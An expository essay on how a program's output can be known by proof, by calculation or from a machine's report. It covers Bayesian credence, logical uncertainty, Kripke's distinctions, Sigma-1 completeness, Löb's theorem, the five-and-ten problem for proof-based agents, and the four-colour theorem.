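# Knowing a program's output: proof, calculation and observed reports

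## Logical facts, programs and reports: the concepts needed

A computer program that uses no randomness gives one output for each input, and that output follows from mathematics alone. But people learn most outputs by running the program and reading the screen, and machines sometimes make errors. People can therefore learn the same fact by reasoning or by observation. Logicians, philosophers and probability theorists have studied how the two compare, and decision theorists have added the practical question of how far someone should change their beliefs or plans because of what a screen showed.

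A small example shows most of the difficulties. A student is asked on a test whether Q is even, where Q is a complicated formula whose value is a whole number. The formula is too long to work out by hand, and nothing about it suggests even rather than odd. She has an old calculator that gets a number's parity (whether it is even or odd) right 99 times in 100 and errs at random. She types in the formula and the display shows "even". How confident should she be that Q is even?

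The textbook answer starts from her credences. A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Before she looks, her credence is 0.5 that Q is even and 0.5 that it is odd; this is her prior. Next comes the likelihood, the probability of the display she saw under each hypothesis: 0.99 if Q is even, 0.01 if Q is odd. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.495 for even and 0.005 for odd. Bayes' rule is to divide the figure for one hypothesis by the total:

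$$P(\text{Q even} \mid \text{display "even"}) = \frac{0.495}{0.495 + 0.005} = 0.99$$

The result is her posterior, the credence she should hold after looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides this step into two operations. She sets her credence in every possibility that conflicts with what she saw to zero, then multiplies her remaining credences by a common factor, here 2, so that they sum to 1.

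| Possibility | Credence before looking | Credence after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even, display shows "even" | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Q is even, display shows "odd" | 0.005 | 0 |
| Q is odd, display shows "even" | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Q is odd, display shows "odd" | 0.495 | 0 |

Her posterior equals the calculator's reliability only because her prior was 50/50. Suppose she notices that Q is the product of two long sums, and she has no idea of the parity of either. A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so her prior for "even" should be 0.75 if she treats the two sums as independent. After seeing the calculator display "even", she would then be about 0.997 confident that Q is even. If it had displayed "odd", she would be only about 0.97 confident that Q is odd, even though the calculator's error rate is the same.

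This also shows how shaky the starting figure can be. The usual defence of 50/50 is the Principle of Indifference, the rule that credence should be spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. But the result depends on how she divides the possibilities. She gets 0.5 if she divides them by the parity of Q, and 0.75 if she divides them by the parities of the two sums. Bayesians disagree about whether any such rule binds a prior, and some hold that any coherent prior is permissible.

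### What the 50% was about

The arithmetic leaves open what the prior of 0.5 measured. The formula has only one value, so Q's parity was fixed before anybody built the calculator and was never a matter of chance. Two of the four rows in the table therefore describe things that could not have happened whatever the calculator did, yet before looking the student gave those two rows half of her total credence.

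A program small enough to follow by hand illustrates the point. It takes a whole number above 1, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. It repeats this until the number is 1, then outputs "even" or "odd" according to how many steps it took. Starting from 6, the numbers are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is eight steps, so the output is "even". Starting from 27, the numbers climb above 9,000 and reach 1 after 111 steps, so the output is "odd", though hardly anyone could tell that from reading the rule.

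This program is deterministic because its instructions and present state determine its next state. Its execution trace is the full list of its states from start to halt. The program's output of "odd" on 27 is a logical fact, a truth that definitions and rules of inference alone settle. A proof is a finite series of statements, each of which is a definition, an axiom or a consequence of earlier statements by a fixed rule. Writing out the 111 steps and counting them is nearly a proof.

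A laptop running the program is a physical object, and a failing memory chip could make it show "even" for 27. The program's output on 27 would still be "odd", because the laptop would have failed to carry out the program. So "the output" can mean either a logical fact about the program or an event on a screen, and the two are easy to confuse. When someone observes such an event and takes it to indicate a logical fact, the event is a report. The calculator's "even" is a report about Q. The student's figure of 99% describes how often such reports agree with the facts.

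The 50% still needs to be explained. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré discussed the same problem in *Science and Hypothesis*, using tables of logarithms. He asked how probable it is that the fifth decimal of a logarithm picked from a table is a 9. Anybody would answer one tenth, although they could calculate the logarithm and find out. Poincaré called this the first degree of ignorance, in which we have all the data but haven't done the calculation. In the second degree, we know the law by which a system develops but not its initial state. For example, we know that the small planets' orbits obey Kepler's laws, but not what their original positions were. The calculator's errors are at best a case of the second degree, since an engineer might know exactly how its circuits work and still be unable to say which keypress will go wrong.

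Poincaré also suggested that such a probability can correspond to a real frequency. Suppose 10,000 logarithms are taken from a table, and each is assigned +1 if its third decimal is even and −1 if it is odd. Poincaré reported a proof that the average of these values is smaller than 0.003, so the numbers of even and odd decimals differ by fewer than 30. For someone who draws a logarithm at random from the table, the probability of one half therefore matches the frequency of even third decimals.

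The student did not draw her formula at random. She is asking about the one formula on the test paper, just as one might ask whether the third decimal of the logarithm of 2, 0.30103, is odd. A frequency among similar formulas can give her a good reason to start at 0.5, but her credence is about Q, not about that frequency. It is more natural to read the 50% as describing the student, namely how she should bet or how surprised she should be, given her reasoning so far. On that reading, it makes sense that the number can change while Q stays the same. It can change even without a calculator, as it did when she noticed that Q was a product.

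She has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a logical fact that remains only because the reasoning has not been done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from ordinary (empirical) uncertainty with the example of a computer whose algorithm we know. We might be unsure of its output because a coin toss we did not see determined the input. Or we might know the input and be unsure because the computer works out the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, and we have not. We could work out the parity by thought alone, but not how the coin landed. In practice people face a mixture of the two. The student with her calculator, for example, is logically uncertain about Q and empirically uncertain about whether the calculator made an error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an extreme case, in which an agent could be certain of a mathematical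 description that picks out its whole universe and remain uncertain about most of what follows from it.

Uncertainty about a logical fact, such as a digit of pi, resembles uncertainty about a coin toss in that both outcomes are already determined. A coin that landed heads was always going to land heads, given the flick of the thumb and the air currents, yet we still say that tails had a probability of one half. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on an online forum about reasoning, makes this comparison and also points out its limit. We can imagine the thumb moving a little differently, but it is much harder to imagine a world in which pi has a different digit.

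The same entry contains an argument that credences of this kind lead to absurd bets. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a very distant digit of pi is odd. Either "odd" or "even" is logically false, and in classical logic a contradiction implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. So half of the bettor's credence is in a case where they win the billion, and a bet on the digit should be worth at least 500 million dollars to them. The mistake is probably in the step from the false parity to the billion. Taking that step requires a refutation of the false parity, and a bettor who had one would no longer be 50% confident. The argument is therefore harmless to a bettor who has not done the calculation, but it is a serious problem for any theory of probability on which the bettor must already have drawn every consequence of what they accept.

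### Necessary is not the same as a priori

Two distinctions are easily confused in discussions of what could have been otherwise. The philosopher Saul Kripke separated them in lectures he gave in 1970.

A truth is necessary if things could not have been otherwise, and contingent if they could. Philosophers often put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. If Q is even, it is even in every possible world. The display showed "even" in the actual world, but in some possible worlds the same student types the same formula and sees "odd". Kripke insists in *Naming and Necessity* that whether a truth is necessary or contingent has nothing to do with what anybody knows.

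The other distinction is about how beliefs are justified. A belief has a priori justification when the reasons for it come from understanding the matter and thinking about it, without appeal to experience, and a posteriori justification when they come partly from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts "2 + 2 = 4" with the claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two more quarts of any liquid make four quarts. Thinking is enough to justify the sum, but justifying the claim about liquids requires measuring them. A person needs some experience to learn what "even" or "plus" means, but that experience is not among the reasons for an a priori belief.

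Kripke considered two reasons why people might treat the two distinctions as one, and thought that both rely on inferences that need to be argued for. First, if a statement is true in every possible world, it can seem that we should be able to run through the worlds in our heads and see that it is. Second, if we know something without looking at the world, it can seem that it would have been true however the world had turned out.

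Kripke used Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, to argue against the idea that necessity brings a priori knowledge with it. If the conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not such a sum, and a finite calculation would show this, so the conjecture is necessarily false if the results of arithmetic are necessary. If it is true, each of these numbers passes the same finite check, and none of them fails it in any possible world. Its truth-value is therefore necessary either way. Yet nobody in Kripke's audience had a proof or a disproof, so nobody there knew a priori whether it was true. Kripke added that further argument was needed to show that anyone could know this a priori, because there might be no proof to find.

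Kripke gave an example that fills the remaining cell of the table, something contingent that a person might know a priori. Suppose people define "one metre" as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain time. Whoever defines it that way knows without measuring that the stick was one metre long at that time. But the stick could have been longer or shorter then, for example at a different temperature. This example is more controversial than the Goldbach one, and little in what follows depends on it.

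| | Justified by reasoning alone | Justified partly by experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | Q's parity, worked out by hand | Q's parity, read off the calculator |
| **Contingent** | The length of the standard metre stick | What the calculator displayed |

In the top row, which is the important one for programs, both cells contain the same truth about Q and differ only in the grounds for believing it. So someone can learn Q's parity from a display even though that parity could not have been otherwise. Kripke's example was a computing machine that reports that a number is prime.

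A belief can rest on a priori grounds without being certain. Kripke pointed out that people often make mistakes when they follow a proof or do a sum. If the student gets one long calculation in twenty wrong, her own working still gives her a priori grounds for an answer, but less reason for confidence than the calculator does.

### Three questions

In principle, it seems possible to know a program's output by proof. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) observe in *Inductive Coherence* that Peano Arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove the output of any computation that halts. This doesn't cover programs that never halt, and some proofs are too long to write down.

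The table above puts knowledge by proof and knowledge from reading a display in separate columns. The columns may mark a difference in kind, or only a difference in how often each method goes wrong. A person who checks a long proof relies on memory and attention, which also fail, at some rate that only experience could reveal.

*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a mathematician who tests a conjecture by computing a special case. The answer to the special case was never a matter of chance, but learning it shifts her confidence in the conjecture, in a way that may be broadly Bayesian. The student's move from 0.5 to 0.99 is the same sort of shift. One question is how such a shift is possible when standard probability theory leaves no room for doubt about logical facts. Another is when the student should rely on her new credence. Suppose Omega, an all-powerful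 being whose word she can trust, asks her which answer it should write on her test sheet in the case where the same calculator had shown "odd". She is now 99% sure that Q is even, but it is unclear whether she should rely on that in her reply.

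## Proving what a program will output

A short program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and prints whether the total is even or odd. Its state consists of i, the next number to add, and s, the total so far. It starts with i = 1 and s = 0. While i is at most 1,000, it adds i to s and then raises i by one. When i reaches 1,001, it prints whether s is even or odd and halts.

If we write each state as (i, s), the execution trace runs (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 6), (5, 10) and so on. After a thousand steps it reaches (1001, 500500), and the program prints "even". It takes very little work to turn this trace into a proof. The premises are the starting state and the program's rules, and each later state becomes a line of its own:

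1. At step 0 the state is (1, 0). (Premise: the starting state.)
2. If the state at step k is (i, s) and i is at most 1,000, then the state at step k + 1 is (i + 1, s + i). (Premise: the adding rule.)
3. If the state at some step is (1001, s), the program prints the parity of s. (Premise: the printing rule.)
4. At step 1 the state is (2, 1). (From lines 1 and 2.)
5. At step 2 the state is (3, 3). (From lines 4 and 2.)

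Line 1,003 gives the state at step 1,000 as (1001, 500500). Line 1,004, that the program prints "even", follows from it by the printing rule.

The method works for every deterministic program because each state follows from the one before by a fixed rule. So every run that halts has a proof of its output, though the proof doesn't show that a particular laptop will go through those states. Garrabrant and colleagues rely on the existence of such proofs when they count every true statement about a computation's output as a theorem, with the execution trace as its proof.

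### How little arithmetic a trace needs

The thousand lines depend on small facts such as 3 + 3 = 6, which a very weak system called Robinson arithmetic can prove. Under its axioms, 0 is not the successor of any number (the successor of a number is that number plus one), every other number is a successor, and different numbers have different successors. A few equations define addition, multiplication and "less than". Robinson arithmetic has no rule of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. Peano Arithmetic has the same basic axioms plus induction. Without induction, Robinson arithmetic cannot even prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers x and y.

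Statements in a system of arithmetic are only about numbers, so logicians have to translate a claim about a program into a claim about numbers. They do this by coding, which assigns a number to every state and to every finite list of states. "The program prints 'even'" becomes "there is a number t that codes a list of states that begins with the starting state, moves from each entry to the next by the program's rules, and ends with the program printing 'even'". Checking the list for a particular t takes a finite amount of routine work.

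A sentence of this shape is a Sigma-1 sentence. It claims that there is a number with a certain property, where the property uses only equations and inequalities, the words "and", "or" and "not", and searches through the numbers below some bound. The Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness*, part of an open textbook of logic, contains a proof that Robinson arithmetic proves every true sentence of this kind. The proof builds up from the simplest cases:

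- Robinson arithmetic proves the correct value of any sum or product of particular numbers. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, write S(x) for the successor of x. Then 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4, and each step uses an axiom for addition.
- It therefore proves every true equation or inequality between particular numbers, and refutes every false one.
- A claim about all the numbers below a bound is equivalent to a finite list of claims. "Every x below 3 has x × x below 5" becomes "0 × 0 is below 5, and 1 × 1 is below 5, and 2 × 2 is below 5".
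- If a sentence of the form "there is a number such that..." is true, some particular number is an example. Robinson arithmetic proves the claim for that number and concludes that there is such a number.

For a program that halts, the example is the number that codes its trace. The result, called Sigma-1 completeness, means that these few axioms can prove the output of every program that halts.

### Shorter proofs

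A thousand-line proof is tedious, and for this program there is a better one. Whenever the program is in state (i, s), the total so far satisfies

$$s = \frac{i(i-1)}{2}$$

This is true at the start, where i = 1 and s = 0. If it is true in one state, it is true in the next, because the program adds i to the total and

$$\frac{i(i-1)}{2} + i = \frac{(i+1)\,i}{2}$$

which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. By induction it is true in every state. The program stops when i = 1,001, so the final total is 1,001 × 1,000 / 2 = 500,500. This is the familiar formula n(n+1)/2 with n = 1,000.

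Finding just the parity of the total takes less work still. Only adding an odd number changes the parity, and there are 500 odd numbers from 1 to 1,000. The total starts even and changes parity an even number of times, so it ends even.

The formula's advantage over the trace grows with the size of the task. If the program adds up the numbers to a trillion, its trace has a trillion steps, but the formula takes one multiplication, 500,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,001. The product is even because the first factor is even. Tracing works for every program that halts, whereas this short proof exists because somebody noticed a pattern in sums of consecutive numbers.

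A general method for finding such patterns would be convenient. Suppose a program called Quick takes the text of any program, an input and a number of steps t. If the program halts on that input within t steps, Quick gives its output. Quick itself never takes more than t/10 steps. We could then write another program, Contrary, that takes a program's text as its input. Contrary uses Quick, with t set very high, to find out what that program would print when given its own text. It then prints "odd" if Quick's answer is "even", and "even" otherwise.

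When Contrary is given its own text, it takes at most t/10 steps to run Quick and a few more to reverse the answer, so it halts well within t steps. Quick's answer must therefore match what Contrary prints. But Contrary prints the opposite of Quick's answer, so Quick cannot exist.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general result of this kind, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. For any reasonable time limit, there are yes-or-no questions that some program can answer within that limit but that no program can answer within a much smaller one. The theorem applies to methods that must work on every input, so particular programs can still have shortcuts, like the one for the sum.

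The theorem also concerns the time needed to find an output, which differs from the length of a proof because a short proof might still be hard to find. It puts only a weak lower limit on proof length. A computer can find any proof of a given length by trying every string of symbols up to that length, and the number of strings grows exponentially with the length. If runs of t steps always had proofs much shorter than the logarithm of t, a computer could beat the time limit by trying all the strings. So some runs have no proof much shorter than that. But the base-2 logarithm of a billion is only about 30, so this argument doesn't rule out proofs far shorter than a billion-step trace.

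Repeated hashing is the usual example of a computation that seems to have no shortcut. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Suppose a program applies SHA-256 to a starting text, then to each result in turn, a billion times in all, and prints the last bit. The only evident way to learn that bit is to compute all billion hashes in order. Cryptographers build systems on the assumption that there is no faster way, but they have not proved it. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that hard computations exist, but it does not establish that repeated hashing is one of them.

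A program that repeatedly applies SHA-256 to its own output must eventually repeat a value, because there are only finitely many strings of 256 bits. After that the values cycle, so later ones can be found without computing every step. For example, if a program starts with 2 and keeps squaring, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77, the values are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. The cycle has four values and 1,000 is a multiple of four, so the thousandth value is 9. For SHA-256, the first repeat probably comes only after about 2^128 applications, which no computer could carry out.

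### Programs that never halt

Everything so far assumed that the program halts. But a program could check each even number from 4 upwards and halt only when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the program halts and its trace disproves the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, so there is no finished trace to turn into a proof. Someone might prove in another way that it never halts, but Sigma-1 completeness does not guarantee that such a proof exists.

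Proving that a program will never halt is sometimes easy. If a deterministic program returns to a state it was in before, it will repeat the same loop forever. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. The argument is the same as Contrary's, without the time limit. Suppose a program could determine whether any given program halts when run on its own text. Someone could then write a second program that runs forever if the first program's answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "runs forever". When run on its own text, the second program would make the first program's answer wrong.

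This limits the search for proofs as well. The Open Logic Project's *Q is C.e.-Complete* (Q here is Robinson arithmetic, not the student's formula) shows that a program halts exactly when Robinson arithmetic proves that it halts. A general test for whether a sentence has a proof would therefore also be a general test for halting, so no such test exists. Someone who has searched for a year without finding a proof that a program halts is in much the same position as someone who has watched the program run for a year, since neither can tell in general whether to give up.

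Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from this, at least for a system that proves only truths. Suppose Peano Arithmetic could prove, of every program that never halts, that it never halts. Then a computer could determine whether any given program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does. Since no program can do this, some program must never halt even though Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that it never halts. Gödel's own theorem is more general. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statement that it can neither prove nor refute.

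Robinson arithmetic proves the output of every program that halts. People sometimes think incompleteness rules this out for some programs, but the only obstacle is the length of the proof.

### Trusting the axioms

A proof shows what a program outputs, provided the axioms are true. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove both that the adding program prints "even" and that it prints "odd". Few mathematicians worry that it is inconsistent. Still, it would be reassuring if Peano Arithmetic could prove, for each sentence B, that if B has a proof in Peano Arithmetic, then B is true.

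The coding that turns traces into numbers also turns proofs into numbers, so the question makes sense within arithmetic. Write □B for the arithmetical sentence which expresses that Peano Arithmetic proves B. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that the hope fails almost completely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, Peano Arithmetic proves □B → B only in the trivial case where it already proves B:

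$$\text{If Peano Arithmetic proves } \Box B \rightarrow B, \text{ then it proves } B.$$

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, roughly "if L has a proof, then B". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct such a sentence in arithmetic. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves □B → B. Then it also proves each of the following:

1. L is equivalent to □L → B. (By the construction of L.)
2. If □L, then □(□L → B). (From line 1, since a proof of L gives a proof of whatever L is equivalent to.)
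3. If □L, then □□L. (Anyone with a proof can check it, and the check is itself a proof that there is a proof.)
4. If □L, then □B. (From lines 2 and 3, by combining the two proofs.)
5. If □L, then B. (From line 4 and the supposition that □B → B.)
6. L. (Line 5 is what L amounts to, by line 1.)
7. □L. (Lines 1 to 6 are a proof of L.)
8. B. (From lines 5 and 7.)

The theorem is surprising because □B → B looks harmless. If B is "0 = 1", then □B → B means that Peano Arithmetic does not prove 0 = 1, that is, that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove this only if it proves 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

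Someone who works through a proof that a program prints "even" needs only the axioms and rules used in it, but someone who learns only that such a proof exists in Peano Arithmetic must also assume that what Peano Arithmetic proves is true. That assumption cannot be proved in Peano Arithmetic itself. Mathematicians accept it because they understand the axioms and think they are true of the whole numbers.

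### An agent that proves its own output

In all these examples, the person reasoning is not part of the program. Löb's theorem causes more trouble when the reasoner is part of the program. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe the standard example, the five-and-ten problem, in *Embedded Agency*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It should obviously take the $10.

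The agent and the universe that pays it are both programs, and each has access to the source code of both. The universe runs the agent and outputs the amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long, fixed time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs x, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

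It seems that the agent should never find a reason to take the $5, since nothing about the universe makes $5 the better choice. But in arithmetic, a sentence "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the whole sentence is true, whatever B is. Among the sentences that the agent looks for, let S be the one in which x is 5 and y is 0. Its first half gives a payoff of $5 for the $5 bill, and its second half gives a payoff of nothing for the $10 bill. The argument then goes as follows:

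1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent searches long enough to find it, or to find another with x greater than y.
3. In either case the agent outputs 5.
4. The universe therefore outputs 5, so the first half of S is true.
5. The agent does not output 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
6. So if S has a proof, S is true. Steps 1 to 5 use only the texts of the two programs, so Peano Arithmetic can prove this.
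7. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves S.
8. The agent finds a proof with x greater than y and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem as given above covers proofs of any length, but the agent's search is limited. Logicians have versions for proofs of bounded length, and the argument still holds if the search is long enough. Every step is valid, and S is true. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing, which is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking time does not help, since the error appears only when the agent has enough time to find the proof.

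A forum post called *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent that waits for a proof of one particular sentence isn't looking for the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant partly concede this, saying that their agent takes the $5 only because its design ties the $5 to finding a proof and makes the $10 the default. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what each action pays, starting with the shortest. That agent takes the $10, because the correct proofs are very short. But somebody could replace the universe with a more complicated program that provably pays the same. The correct proofs would then get longer while the spurious ones hardly would, so the agent would find a spurious proof first.

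*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses a less artificial agent. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a proposal for how agents should choose when outcomes depend on their decision procedure as well as their physical acts.) For each action, this agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which Peano Arithmetic proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, choosing the $10 bill if the two bills tie. Instead of a time limit, it has an oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a sentence has a proof.

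Suppose the first payoff the agent checks is $0 for taking the $10 and $5 for taking the $5. If Peano Arithmetic proved that the agent does not take the $10, it would also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", because the "if" part would be provably false. The agent would then record $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, and take the $5. So Peano Arithmetic proves that if it proves the agent does not take the $10, then the agent does not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5 even though it is looking for the best payoff and has no special sentence built in.

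Benson-Tilsen proved that for agents of this kind the choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff the agent checks first for each action. Applied to the two bills, the result looks like this:

| Payoff checked first for taking the $10 | Payoff checked first for taking the $5 | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

The universe is the same in all three rows. An agent that can lose $5 because of the order in which it checks a list is not comparing its options in any useful sense.

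### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair in which the agent first checks, for each possible action, whether Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent will not take it. If there is such a proof, the agent takes that action at once. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, called this playing chicken with the universe. Like Contrary, the agent makes any such prediction false.

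With the rule in place, the agent takes the $10. From the universe's text, Peano Arithmetic proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5". Suppose it also proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent cannot get both $10 and $0, so Peano Arithmetic would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved something false. Therefore, if Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, the agent finds only the correct payoffs and never acts on the rule.

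Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent's program. The same reasoning shows that the agent takes only the closed box and gets the $1,000,000.

Benson-Tilsen lists several drawbacks of the rule. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, if such an agent is certain that it will not take the $10, it has to divide by zero, because the probability of any payoff given that it takes the $10 is 0/0. The obvious counterpart of Nesov's rule is to take any action that has probability zero, but in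 at least one theory of probability for mathematical statements, that may only raise the action's probability to something infinitely small.

The oracle is also a drawback, because it would solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can do. An earlier post by Slepnev, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), described an agent that needs no oracle because it searches only for proofs up to a maximum length. Slepnev later complained that this maximum is arbitrary, since nothing in the universe's program determines it. Nesov's rule can work with length limits, but the agent must then allow longer proofs about what it will not do than about payoffs. Otherwise the check could miss two short proofs of conflicting payoffs, because the proof that combines them is longer than either.

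There may be no milder fix for agents like Benson-Tilsen's. In the third row of the table, the agent checks the highest possible payoff first for each action. If Peano Arithmetic proved that this agent would not take some action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action, and Peano Arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Checking the highest payoff first therefore works like Nesov's rule. Benson-Tilsen proved that it is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the actions' payoffs are.

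A more obvious remedy is to give the agent some doubt about itself. Real hardware fails occasionally, so a real agent should never be certain of what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still follow the spurious argument on the assumption that it is in one. A little doubt also doesn't ensure that the agent's expectations are sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It might reason that if it went right it would be insane, which would cause other harm, and so go left. It would then never find out whether the right-hand path was better.

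Forcing the agent to try every action occasionally, at times it cannot predict, gives it real evidence about the results of each action, but that evidence can be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single unpredictable theft may go unpunished because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. The applicant might then wrongly conclude that stealing is generally worthwhile, even though the interviewer would reject an applicant who planned to steal.

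### Choosing without knowing

Nesov (2010) had argued earlier, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, that an agent normally does not fully know its own decision while choosing. Nesov considered a universe that is a program without inputs and contains the agent. The agent still has something to decide, he argued, even though the program's text determines its output, because the agent need not have worked that output out. Statements about the agent's own decision are unusual because the agent usually cannot infer whether they are true, but can make them true or false as it likes. Once it has settled one of them, much about the universe's output follows.

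On this account, the agent compares statements such as "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $5, I get $5". One of them has a false "if" part, but both options look possible because the agent cannot tell which while it is still deciding. If it could prove that it will not take the $5, it could prove both that taking the $5 pays nothing and that it pays a fortune, and the comparison would be useless. A follow-up post, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, says that the agent's action is provably one of the available options, but that the agent cannot prove it is any particular one.

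Nesov wrote only that agents "normally" do not know their decisions beforehand, but one commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post wrote that decision making is "all about lack of logical transparency". That seems too strong as a claim about people. Someone offered a choice between $10 and $5 knows that they will take the $10, and can still see that taking the $5 would leave them with less. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a person may even think something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5, without it doing any harm. Knowing one's decision causes trouble when that knowledge is used to compare the options. People manage to keep it out of the comparison, but nobody has yet written down a fully satisfactory rule by which a formal agent can do the same. Nesov's rule avoids the problem by ensuring that the agent never has the knowledge.

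All this is consistent with Sigma-1 completeness. An agent that searches for proofs up to a maximum length is an ordinary program that halts, so its trace can be written out as a proof of what it will do. But the trace includes the whole search, so this proof is longer than any the search could reach. The agent can learn its decision in advance only through a shortcut, just as the formula n(n+1)/2 is a shortcut for adding the numbers from 1 to n. In the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem provides such a shortcut.

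The agent with an oracle is different, because its trace contains the oracle's answers, and Peano Arithmetic cannot always prove that a sentence has no proof. People who study the agent from outside can still prove that it takes the $10, by the argument given above for Nesov's rule. That argument assumes that Peano Arithmetic proves only truths. The agent reasons within Peano Arithmetic, which by Löb's theorem cannot prove that assumption, so the agent cannot use the same argument to reach its decision.

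## Reading an output off a machine: reason or experience

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke describes a machine that computes whether a number is prime. He argues that a user who believes its answer without doing the calculation relies on knowledge of the laws of physics and the machine's construction. The belief is therefore a posteriori, though someone who did the calculation could know the same fact a priori.

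This seems right when a person could test the number by hand, but some numbers are far too large for that. Jackson (2018), in *What is a Theorem?*, gives the example of 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. Mathematicians accept the theorem that this number is prime because computers ran a test on it, and nobody will repeat that test with pencil and paper. If Kripke's account applies here too, everyone who knows this theorem knows it from experience. In the late 1970s, after a computer helped to prove the four-color theorem about maps, philosophers began to argue about whether mathematics could contain such theorems.

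### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. They showed, largely by hand, that such a map must contain at least one of 1,834 small arrangements of countries.

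Their program then checked the arrangements one at a time. Replacing an arrangement with a simpler one gives a smaller map, which needs no more than four colours because the original was assumed to be the smallest map that needs five. The program checked that a four-colouring of the smaller map always leads to a four-colouring of the original, sometimes after swapping some colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original needs five colours, so no such map exists.

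The computer ran for over a month, according to Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, and nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer. (They describe the program as checking that 1,834 graphs are four-colourable. That makes the task sound too easy, since the difficulty lies in fitting each arrangement to the rest of the map.)

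Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematics had now become partly experimental. The argument is roughly this:

1. A carefully written program reported that all the arrangements pass the check.
2. Carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
3. So all the arrangements pass the check.
4. If they do, four colours are enough for every map. (Appel and Haken's written argument.)
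5. So four colours are enough for every map.

Line 2 is a claim about a machine's reliability, and only experience can support that claim. Tymoczko accepted that people know the theorem, but if they need line 2 to reach it, their knowledge is empirical.

Tymoczko also imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who proves many results that others can check. Simon later announces results too hard for anyone else to verify, and mathematicians begin to write "Simon says" in their proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form and is more respectable only because there is better evidence that computers are reliable.

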